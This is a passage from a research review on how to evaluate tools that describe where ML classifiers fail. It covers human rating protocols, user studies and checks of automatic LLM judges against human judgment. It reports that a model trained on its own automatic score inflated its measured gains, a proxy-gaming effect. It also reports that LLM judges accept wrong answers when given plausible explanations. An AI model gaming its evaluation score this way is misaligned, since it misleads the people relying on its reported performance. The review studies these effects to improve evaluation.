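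Experts provide better evidence through 1,500 pairwise comparisons in three fields. Their rankings agreed closely with the judge's in financial analysis (a Kendall correlation of 0.97) and social science (0.85), but less so in biomedical science (0.53). This supports the judge's pairwise rankings in at least two fields. It doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate than rubric scores, because the experts only made comparisons.

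If all of a tool's descriptions are trivial, one of them will still win a pairwise comparison. A rubric can give every description a 0, and it can show why a description is weak, which a verdict on the better of two answers can't. In financial analysis, for example, Kimi K2.5 scored 4.52 for grounding its hypotheses in the facts but 3.09 for insight, so its hypotheses were well supported but rather obvious.

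An evaluator could first use a rubric to discard failure descriptions that score 0 for relevance or significance, then compare the rest in pairs. Twenty descriptions make 190 pairs, or 380 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders, so a large evaluation may have to sample the pairs. The two descriptions in a pair should concern the same model and the same user's goal. If the rubric and the comparisons rank two tools differently, the evaluator should report both results.

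### What to record about the ratings

A rating depends on the reader as well as the sentence, so it is hard to interpret without knowing who gave it. The human raters in these three studies had different backgrounds and saw different things.

| Study | Who rated | What they brought to the task | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Three of the paper's authors | Research expertise in machine learning but not in most other fields | The goal and the hypothesis, but not which prompt had produced it |
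| *ProbeLLM* | Four doctoral students and one undergraduate | A background in machine learning and language processing | Several failures from a cluster and its description, sometimes with a simpler one for comparison |
| Zhong, Jiang and colleagues | Two or three people per field | Senior doctoral study or professional practice in the field | The facts of the case, two unlabelled answers and the rubric |

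An evaluator should publish the same details for each rater, including whether the rater helped build the tool. Novelty ratings depend on what the rater knew about the particular model as well as on general expertise. Before raters see any descriptions, they should list the failures they already know or suspect. The evaluator should keep these lists to check claims of novelty.

The order in which raters see information also affects their ratings. They can judge relevance first, from the goal and the description alone. They should rate novelty next, before they see the measured accuracy, which can make the failure seem obvious. To rate significance, they need to know the size of the group in real use, the model's error rate on it, the likely harm and any proposed repair. If the evaluator adds example images, the record should state who chose them and whether they were typical, because one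 striking photograph of a misclassified bird can make a rare and harmless failure seem important.

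## Testing whether people can use the descriptions

Ratings record only what people think of a description. A ranger who calls a description useful may still trust the classifier exactly as before. An evaluator can observe how people use a description at four stages. Suppose the ranger has just read "a waterbird photographed on land".

| Stage | What the ranger does | What the evaluator measures |
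|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Sorts new photographs by whether the description fits | Agreement with a careful sorting |
| Belief | Estimates the classifier's accuracy on the photographs that fit | Distance from the measured 60% |
| Reliance | Accepts or overrides the classifier's label for each photograph | Accuracy of her final labels |
| Repair | Uses the description to collect training data or retrain the classifier | Accuracy on held-out photographs of the group |

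Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The ranger may know that the classifier is unreliable on waterbirds on land but be unable to correct it, because she can't identify the birds either.

### Forming a belief from examples

In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested 180 descriptions written by 15 computer science students in a controlled study. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. They looked at groups of photographs and wrote down where they thought an object detector underperformed. The detector was a ResNet-18 network fine-tuned on COCO, with no deliberately planted failures.

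The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that drew photographs at random from the detector's errors, as a developer without a tool might. Each method produced four groups for each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), 60 in all. Every student described 12 groups, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them, and three students described each group. The screen showed 20 photographs at a time, with the detector's errors outlined in red. The student wrote one description, marked the photographs it fitted and rated how hard it had been to write.

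Johnson and colleagues could test 136 of the 180 descriptions against their threshold of a 20-point performance gap.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, of those tested | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct, if every untested description was wrong | 53% | 33% | 30% |
| Correct, if every untested description was right | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Photographs that fitted, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

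The second and third rows are based on assumed counts of 32 correct descriptions out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for the baseline. These counts match the published percentages and the overall total of 70 correct out of 136, although the paper's appendix gives slightly different numbers of tested descriptions.

Domino's lead over the random-errors baseline is statistically significant, and the lead would remain even if all of Domino's untested descriptions were wrong and all of the baseline's were right. PlaneSpot's lead is not significant. Students who saw only a random handful of errors were right about a third of the time, so PlaneSpot's 49% is not enough to show that the tool works.

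The significance test treats the 136 descriptions as independent, although each group had three readers and each student wrote 12 descriptions. If descriptions of the same group tend to be right or wrong together, the true uncertainty is larger than the test implies. The 38-point difference between Domino and the baseline has a standard error of about 9.5 points by the published figures, so it would probably remain significant after a sizeable correction. PlaneSpot's results would become even less certain.

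The number of photographs a description fitted was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Domino and PlaneSpot had nearly the same number of fitting photographs but differed by 24 points in correctness. Across the descriptions of both tools' groups, the rank correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the size of the performance gap was 0.08, which is not significant. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two tools' groups. The students also found both tools' groups easier to describe than random errors, so feeling that one has recognized the pattern isn't a reliable sign of correctness either.

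The three students who saw each group of photographs often described it differently. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. One group they agreed on was "broccoli on pizza". For another 30%, all three descriptions differed from one another. The scoring was lenient, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

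When the three students described the same group differently, more than one of them could be correct. In a pilot study, participants who could write freely often joined two ideas with "or", such as a giraffe in silhouette or a giraffe with a striped animal. The main study asked for a single idea, so students who saw two patterns in a group had to choose one.

### What the students' results imply for machine-written descriptions

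The 73% measures how well Domino's groups worked when computer science students interpreted them. The students wrote the sentences themselves and never saw Domino's own phrases, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of those phrases. A language model that interprets the same groups could do better or worse.

If three students see three different patterns in 20 photographs, a model's one-sentence description would give its user only one of several possible readings and hide the disagreement. An evaluator can have the model describe each group of photographs several times, or have several models describe it, and count the distinct answers.

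A language model would also be given the same photographs, which the tools chose partly for their errors, so even if it summarized them very well, its descriptions would be little more correct. It can also make mistakes that people would avoid. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that automatic descriptions of groups are often nonsensical, and *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Domino produced "mammoth" in a bird classification task.

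People also have to interpret a sentence that a machine wrote, whereas the student who wrote "broccoli on pizza" already knew what she meant. To separate these effects, an evaluator could have a language model describe the same 60 groups and test its sentences with the same labelling rules. A second set of participants could then use the sentences to sort new images without seeing the original photographs.

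Several students wanted more images to check their descriptions against. AdaVision, an interactive testing tool by Gao and colleagues (2022), retrieves such images, and Johnson and colleagues list its user study among the few that checked whether people's hypotheses were correct. They warn that such tools mostly retrieve examples similar to those that already support the hypothesis, and suggest retrieving counterexamples instead. A user who suspects that a classifier fails on "birds in forests" would then see forest birds that it labels correctly, which might correct a false belief before anyone spends money on it.

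### Deciding when to rely on the model

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested how people use true descriptions of an AI system's weaknesses. They recruited 225 crowdworkers for three tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the system's answers, and 25 saw both the answers and the descriptions. Everyone labelled 30 items.

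The researchers simulated the AI system, which let them set its accuracy. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For each item in a weak group, people in the third condition saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The software decided which items the sentence applied to, so the experiment did not test the understanding stage.

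People given both AI help and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on two of the three tasks, hotel reviews and birds. But this comparison combines the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having AI help. Comparing the two groups with AI help isolates the effect of the descriptions, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any task. With 25 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. For birds, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between people with descriptions and people working alone ran from 0 to 16 points.

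The description helped most clearly in one group where the system did poorly, confusing two species of woodpecker. People who saw only the system's answers did worse there than people working alone, and significantly worse than people who also saw the description. The description therefore seems to have kept the system from misleading people who could already tell the woodpeckers apart.

On the hotel reviews, people scored well below what they could have achieved using the descriptions. A review is either real or fake, so anyone who knows that the system is usually wrong on a group of reviews can choose the opposite answer. A person who accepted the system's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it in both weak groups would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The system alone gets 22 right, or 73%, and people's average accuracy was lower than that in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues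 think people may not have known whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. Adding "so choose the other answer" to the descriptions would test this explanation.

On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate and corrected the system's mistakes without being warned about them, so descriptions of those mistakes couldn't help much.

Ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the system again did not differ significantly between people who saw descriptions and people who saw only the answers, although the woodpecker results show that behaviour could change. A questionnaire alone would have missed that change. In an exploratory analysis, people with descriptions improved by about 0.6 points per item on the reviews, or roughly 18 points from the first item to the last. A test with only five items might have missed this improvement.

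### Learning machine-written rules before the task

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested machine-written descriptions. The task was to decide whether a blurred photograph from a car showed a traffic light, with help from an object detector. They first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the detector. An algorithm then looked for groups of images on which people relied on the detector too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Over several rounds, one description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

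Before the test, participants took a lesson on each of ten groups. They labelled an example, learned whether they and the detector had been right, and then read the group's description along with advice to use or ignore the detector there. They could also browse other images from the group. Each condition had 50 crowdworkers, who labelled 20 images.

| Condition | Accuracy | Chose "Use AI answer" |
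|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – |
| Person with detector | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| With lessons and descriptions | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| With lessons, descriptions and advice beside each image | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| With advice beside each image, no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| With simpler lessons on Domino's groups, no descriptions | 80.4% | 24.4% |

Lessons with descriptions raised accuracy by 5.4 points over using the detector without lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). None of the other conditions differed significantly from that baseline. Advice beside each image made people press the detector's button far more often, but they were no more accurate. How often people rely on the detector is therefore a poor measure of success, and evaluators should measure the accuracy of their final decisions.

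It's less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. The simpler lessons used different groups and also omitted the descriptions, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The two kinds of lesson differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, which is well within chance. In a separate simulation on the same kind of road images, the algorithm's groups matched the true ones barely better than chance (0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Practice with feedback may therefore account for much of the gain. A condition with the same groups and lessons but no descriptions would show whether the descriptions helped.

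The comparison group also received some failure descriptions, because everyone read a card giving the detector's accuracy on several kinds of image, for example 62% with one to four traffic lights and 86% with none. The study therefore measures what the lessons added to a short list of weaknesses. Their effect compared with no information could be larger.

Mozannar and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the model's help, people scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People who saw advice beside each question but had no lessons scored 69.8%, though this drop was not significant after correction. The lessons may have had little to add because the model already gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some explanations expressed uncertainty. The result does not establish a general limit on descriptions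 of language models, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and current models make different mistakes and may express doubt differently.

An earlier experiment by members of the same team linked people's beliefs about an AI system to how they relied on it. Participants described in their own words where a simulated system was weak. About half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better with the system than the rest. Their correct beliefs may have helped, but more attentive people might do better on both tasks. To test the effect of the belief itself, an evaluator has to give correct descriptions to randomly chosen participants.

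### Repairing the model with a phrase

*Clarify* used people's descriptions directly in retraining. Lee and colleagues recruited 26 native English speakers online who had some programming experience but did not necessarily know any machine learning. Each worked on Waterbirds and on CelebA's hair-colour task. The screen showed one class at a time, with correctly classified pictures on the left and misclassified ones on the right, and participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it".

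After each attempt, CLIP sorted the pictures by how well they fitted the phrase, and the tool displayed an error score. If a is the best accuracy with which this sorting separates errors from correct answers, counting both kinds equally, then

error score = 2 × (a − 0.5)

so a useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Participants could try as many phrases as they liked and spent 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. The software then used a phrase to divide the training images of the class in two and retrained the classifier's last layer, always concentrating on whichever half had the higher error.

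The table compares the average over participants with ordinary training on the same image features.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| With participants' phrases | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy improved greatly while average accuracy fell slightly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by about 6 points but average accuracy fell by about 12, which many developers would not accept. The best participant did much better, with 82.5% on the worst group and 90.7% on average, and beat one of the paper's authors on both.

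These figures use each participant's best phrase, chosen by the retrained model's accuracy on its worst group. Outside a benchmark, a user wouldn't know the groups and would have to choose by the error score, so the results would probably be somewhat lower.

The gains also don't show that the phrases were correct. Participants' best phrases for CelebA include "men", which names the documented failure, but also "pink", "smiles" and "white backgrounds", which have no obvious connection to it. The standard deviation across the 26 participants was only 3.1 points, so even the least successful of these phrases must have left the worst group at about 68% or higher, more than double the result of ordinary training. Balancing the classes raised it almost as far without any phrase. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the retraining method, regardless of the phrase. A control with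 random phrases would show how much the content of the description adds.

Lee and colleagues also used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 weak groups, such as "sliding door" pictures that show cars. Retraining with their phrases raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Part of the gain could be chance, because they chose the phrases using images from the same validation set on which they measured it. The groups were mostly genuine, since the original model also did worse on them in 25 of 31 classes of ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of photographs.

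They compared their phrases with the top keyword from B2T for the same classes. The original model's accuracy on images that matched B2T's keywords was 45.2%, and retraining with those keywords lowered it slightly, to 44.3%. People found groups on which the model was less accurate than on B2T's groups, and their phrases were more useful for repairing the model. But these people were experts who had built the tool, and the tool suggested keywords to them from automatic captions. The comparison supports having people check and improve machine-written descriptions more than it supports doing without them.

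### Designing a study of use

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a tool's descriptions help rangers use the bird classifier. Each ranger labels photographs with the classifier's answer on the screen, and the main outcome is the accuracy of the final labels. The evaluator assigns rangers at random to one of four conditions:

1. The classifier's answers and its overall accuracy.
2. The same, plus a random sample of the classifier's errors.
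3. The same as the first, plus the tool's descriptions.
4. The same as the first, plus descriptions that are false but equally long and plausible.

The second condition shows whether the descriptions are more useful than just looking at errors. Students in Johnson and colleagues' study who looked at errors reached a correct description about a third of the time. The fourth condition shows whether rangers benefit from the content of the descriptions or become more careful after any warning. If possible, neither the rangers nor the person analysing the results should know who is in which condition until the analysis is finished.

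False descriptions are also useful when mixed with true ones in a single list. The evaluator might add "a bird on a fence" after checking that the classifier does as well on such birds as on average. If rangers who see the list override the classifier more often on waterbirds on land but no more often on fence birds, they are distinguishing the true warning from the false one. If their overrides increase equally for both, the false warning has led them to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The evaluator should tell participants beforehand that some descriptions may be wrong, and should use archived photographs so that no real decision depends on the participants' answers.

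A random sample would contain few photographs that fit a given description. Only one in ten bird photographs shows a waterbird on land, so a ranger who labels 20 would see about two. The evaluator can include more of them but should then weight the results by how often such photographs occur in ordinary use. Suppose half of the test photographs fit the description, and reading it raises accuracy by 20 points on those but lowers it by 3 points on the rest because it makes rangers too suspicious in general. The average gain in the test would be 8.5 points. In ordinary use, the description would lower accuracy by 0.7 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7).

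The number of participants follows from the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points at the 5% level, each condition needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their scores. In the traffic light study, s was about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would therefore take about 63 people per condition, and a 2-point difference about 392. Comparing several conditions requires more, because of the correction for multiple tests.

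Most of that variation came from the short test. With 20 images and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 9 points. If everyone labelled 40 images, s would fall to about 7.7 points, and 38 people per condition would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. When participants are hard to recruit, as rangers and doctors are, lengthening the test may be easier than finding more people, as long as the longer test doesn't tire them.

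Measuring understanding and belief in the same study helps explain a disappointing result. If rangers sort the photographs correctly and estimate the classifier's accuracy well but still accept its wrong labels, they may need advice on what to do. If they can't sort the photographs, the description needs rewording. Answering these questions may change how rangers treat the classifier, so the evaluator should wait until after the labelling task to question half of them.

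To test whether the descriptions help people repair a classifier, the evaluator can give several teams the same budget for new training photographs. Some teams receive true descriptions, some receive false ones and some choose photographs without descriptions. The evaluator then compares the retrained classifiers on held-out photographs, both for the described groups and overall.

### Evidence from working teams

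The participants in these experiments were crowdworkers, volunteers recruited online and computer science students, and the tasks lasted from a few minutes to about an hour. None of the experiments followed a working team. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Singla and colleagues (2021), in which data scientists from industry used a tool's output to form hypotheses about an image classifier, but nobody checked whether the hypotheses were correct.

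Recent evaluations have mostly recorded opinions. The AI practitioners in the *NEMO* study ranked explanations of errors, and the students in the *ProbeLLM* study rated descriptions for usefulness, but neither group had to act on them. AuditBench measured success at an investigation, but the investigator was a language model. No published trial appears to have given practitioners machine-written failure descriptions and tracked their later decisions.

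There is better evidence that descriptions written by people can lead to action. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru reported that commercial face analysis systems were much less accurate on women with darker skin. According to Johnson and colleagues, this finding informed campaigns that led to fundamental changes in how developers assemble face datasets. The finding was specific, easy to understand, and about a serious harm, but it also had public advocates, which an automatically generated list usually lacks.

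Teams may also have reasons not to fix a failure they accept as real. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that fixing one problem often caused unrelated ones, so they sometimes avoided updating a model. A description may then be more useful for warning users than for asking developers for a fix. A study of how teams use descriptions in practice should therefore count changed instructions, delayed releases and restricted uses as well as retrained models.

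A company could run such a study with little extra work. Once a tool's descriptions have passed a test on held-out data, the company gives a random half of them to the development team immediately and holds back the rest for three months. It should exclude any failure that could endanger someone. After the three months, it compares what the team did about each half and how much the model's accuracy changed on the described groups. If accuracy improved equally on both halves, the team was probably already fixing these problems, or general updates to the model had fixed them.

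## Checking automatic scores against human judgment

An automatic score can predict how people would rate a description or whether the description would help them. A score that predicts ratings well may not predict usefulness. For example, a language model and a park ranger might both give "a bird that is hard to make out" full marks for clarity, but the description won't change how the ranger uses the classifier. Agreement with human ratings is easier to test than usefulness because it requires only ratings. VisDiff's judge passed such a test with a correlation of 0.80.

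### Machine and crowd estimates of validity

D5 allows a direct comparison because a model and people both estimated validity. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,138 averaged crowdworker judgments, the kind of judgment it replaces. For the 13 discoveries that passed human testing in 2023, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71. The table shows seven of these discoveries.

| Discovery (shortened) | Machine | Crowd |
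|---|---|---|
| References pop culture | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Discusses coronavirus | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Has an informal tone | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The machine's validity estimate was at least twice the crowd's for 11 of the 13 discoveries. A user who required a validity of at least 0.20 would keep nine discoveries by the machine's estimates but only two by the crowd's. The machine's ranking is more reliable than its estimates, though it also contains large mistakes. It puts vivid imagery second, compared with joint seventh in the crowd's ranking, and coronavirus seventh, compared with joint first. With only 13 points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

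The machine's and the crowd's estimates for vivid imagery differ by 0.36, which sampling error can't explain. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 for the machine's estimate and 0.05 for the crowd's, and picking the best of 60 candidates might add another 0.06. The machine and the crowd must therefore have labelled the poems differently.

The crowd isn't necessarily right. Its rating scale counts "Likely Yes" as 0.75, and doubtful answers pull the average towards 0.5, which makes validity look smaller. If the crowd's certainty averages 0.8 on texts that fit a description and 0.2 on the rest, a true validity of 0.35 becomes 0.21. But for 0.45 to become 0.09, the two averages would have to be only 0.2 apart, which would mean the crowd could barely tell which poems fit.

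### Training a system on its own score

Zhong and colleagues also trained Flan-T5, an open language model, to score better on the machine's estimate. Each training problem was to describe how four texts differed from four others. If one group were "dog, cat, pig, cow" and the other "phone, laptop, desk, cup", a good answer would be "mentions an animal". For each of 30,000 problems, the model generated eight hypotheses, scored them itself, and learned to produce the highest-scoring one.

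On new problems, the automatic validity score rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the validity score from crowdworkers rose from 0.07 to 0.10 (p = 0.02). The automatic score rose five times as much, so relying on it alone would have overstated the improvement that people found.

This is a general risk of optimising a proxy, a measure used in place of what it is supposed to track. Each machine score combines a hypothesis's validity with the scorer's error, so the hypothesis with the highest of eight scores tends to be both better than average and overrated. Fresh data doesn't remove the overrating, because the scorer makes the same kinds of mistake on new texts. If it tends to accept vague phrases, training on its scores teaches the model to write them.

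In a simple model where a score's errors are unrelated to real validity, the share of a gain that is real equals r², where r is the correlation between the score and real validity. A correlation of 0.71 would make about half of the gain real. The observed share of one fifth corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

However, the crowd's scores were already much lower than the machine's before training. In relative terms, the machine's score rose by 68% and the crowd's by 43%, but the crowd's gain is uncertain enough that the two relative gains could be equal. The experiment therefore clearly shows that the machine's score overstates the size of an improvement, but it gives weaker evidence that training made the overstatement worse. It is safest to report results with a different score from the one used to select or train the descriptions, and to have people check some of the descriptions.

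### Agreement on explanations of program failures

High agreement can also be an artefact of the sample. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) compared how language models and people judge explanations of why a program fails a test. GPT-5 mini explained each of eight bugs three times, giving 24 explanations. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, read a short note on the true cause of each bug and marked every explanation pass or fail on four criteria. Three models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) judged the same explanations.

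| Criterion | People's verdicts that were "pass" | Judges' verdicts that were "pass" | Judges' agreement with people | Best possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 66.7% |

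The judges' figures are averages over the three models. The last column shows the score a judge would get by always siding with the majority of participants, calculated from how much the participants agreed with one another.

On all four criteria, the average judge agreed with people less often than a judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have. Such a judge would agree with people as often as people pass explanations, which is 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did pass every explanation on the next-steps criterion, and its 90.3% agreement was the best result there. Kappa is between −0.02 and 0.16 for the 12 combinations of judge and criterion. These results don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria.

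The sample made a better result almost impossible. On the first three criteria, the best possible agreement equals the share of passes. This can happen only if each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of the participants. The study therefore had no explanation that most people considered wrong, so it couldn't test whether a judge would catch one. On brevity, people disagreed so much that even a perfect judge would have reached only 66.7% agreement.

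The judge may also have behaved differently in the main experiment. There, GPT-5 mini judged its own explanations, and those written with full debugging information averaged 1.4 points out of 6. In the comparison with people, the judge's pass rates for explanations of this kind add up to 3.5 points on four criteria alone. The comparison left out four of the 12 bugs, but the average would still be 2.3 if those had all scored zero. Whatever the cause, a validation supports a judge's scores only in the set-up that the evaluator tested.

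### How a plausible reason changes the verdict

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judge models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges had no answer key and had to check each answer against the image. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the explanation that came with them.

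| Accompanying text | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

With a plain justification, the judges accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly shows this problem. It fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted about 9 more of the 84 right answers.

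Cai and colleagues separate two things that accuracy mixes together. Discriminability, d′, measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant it is to accept any answer:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)  and  c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the averages above, adding a plain justification raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before, but much more likely to accept both.

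A sensible-sounding reason for the particular answer was enough to make judges reject fewer answers. Generic wording that could accompany any answer made them slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from another question made them much stricter. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the rated amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the drop in rejections.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on their own, yet the explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions on the main set, where they rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations on a second dataset.

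For failure descriptions, the obvious precaution is to remove any stated cause before judging. A tool may write "the model fails on waterbirds on land because it has learned to rely on water". The judge needs only the part before "because" to decide whether the description matches a reference or fits an image. Marked-up example images carry the same risk. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 57.5% to 50.3%, although the box only showed where that object was.

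### Whether a good score means a useful explanation

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations that already scored well were also helpful. A statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models explained each forecast in prose, using numbers for how much each input had raised or lowered it. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The readers in the new tests were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

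| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict the effect of changing an input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

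None of the gains is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit on the first four tasks.

The second experiment also included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The rise was clear for the real explanation (p = 0.002) and borderline for the placebo (p = 0.051), and the two did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence more than its content did. But the effect is small, and in the first experiment adding the explanation to the same data did not raise confidence significantly (p = 0.62).

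For the last row, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the model's inputs so that its forecasts were wrong. The explanations faithfully described how the model had used the false inputs, and made the forecasts seem sensible. Readers flagged 15% of these forecasts as unreliable, half as many as without an explanation. They were also more likely to trust the sound forecasts. By Cai and colleagues' formulas, the explanations hardly changed how well readers could tell good forecasts from bad ones (d′ was 1.12 without them and 1.09 with them), but made readers more inclined to trust forecasts overall (c fell from −1.08 to −1.58).

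*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) found that a score can help people. Participants read a question about an image, a model's answer and its explanation, then decided whether the answer was correct. They could not see the image, much like a blind person using such a model. Each condition had 30 participants per dataset, who gave 300 judgments in total.

Some participants also saw a quality score, the product of two parts. The first part is the share of visual details in the explanation that a model confirms against the image, using yes/no questions that a language model writes from the explanation. The second part measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the combined score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they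 believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Participants also did better with this score than with a random number, so the benefit did not come from just seeing a score.

These figures exclude "unsure" responses. If the score led people to answer "unsure" on the hardest questions, accuracy on the rest would rise even if their judgment had not improved, so the share of "unsure" responses should be reported with the accuracy.

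The two studies are compatible because their scores measure different things. Plausibility and coherence are properties of the text, and in He and colleagues' tests a plausibility score was almost the same for right and wrong predictions, with an average difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for the combined score. The combined score also gave people information from an image they couldn't see, whereas Lukassen and colleagues' explanations restated data that the readers already had.

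He and colleagues also tested how much calibration matters. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of predictions scored 0.8 are correct. Differences in the scores' calibration accounted for about 60% of the variation in participants' accuracy, though the comparison covered only a few kinds of score. Changing the label on the screen made little difference.

Porbeck and colleagues provide evidence in favour of judges, despite their weak agreement with people. They had models repair the bugs with the help of the explanations. With three pieces of debugging information, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the failing test in 89.1% of attempts with the top quarter of explanations by score, 34.1% with the bottom quarter and 50.0% with no explanation. A bad explanation may therefore be worse than none. But the quarters pool attempts across bugs, and an easy bug is easier both to explain and to repair.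 Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would separate the effect of the explanation from the difficulty of the bug.

### From single predictions to patterns of failure

All of these studies except D5 concern explanations of a single answer, forecast or bug. A failure description makes a claim about a whole group of cases, so the studies' findings may not all apply to it.

A judge or reader who assesses the sentence itself is probably also inclined to accept it because it is plausible. "The model fails on waterbirds on land because it relies on water" sounds right to anyone who knows the literature, whether or not this classifier relies on water. The risk is smaller when a model only labels whether each image fits the description, and software computes the performance gap from those labels. The labels can still be wrong, as D5 shows, but a persuasive reason is less likely to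 affect the result.

An evaluator of failure descriptions can also test a claim about a group on labelled held-out examples. He and colleagues' participants lacked this advantage. Nobody can check a single prediction without the right answer, so its reader needs indirect signs of quality. Showing the ranger the accuracy and the number of photographs used to measure it would probably help her more than a quality score for the sentence, but this is an inference, since He and colleagues did not test descriptions of groups.

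Research on the insides of language models comes closer in form, because it describes patterns. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey descriptions of what a component of a model responds to, such as "legal clauses". In the most common test, a second language model uses the description to predict how strongly the component will respond to each word. In the study that introduced this test, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at recognizing patterns rather than the quality of the description. They also find that researchers in this field use human evaluation less than those in related fields, partly because it is expensive and people find it hard to say what a component does.

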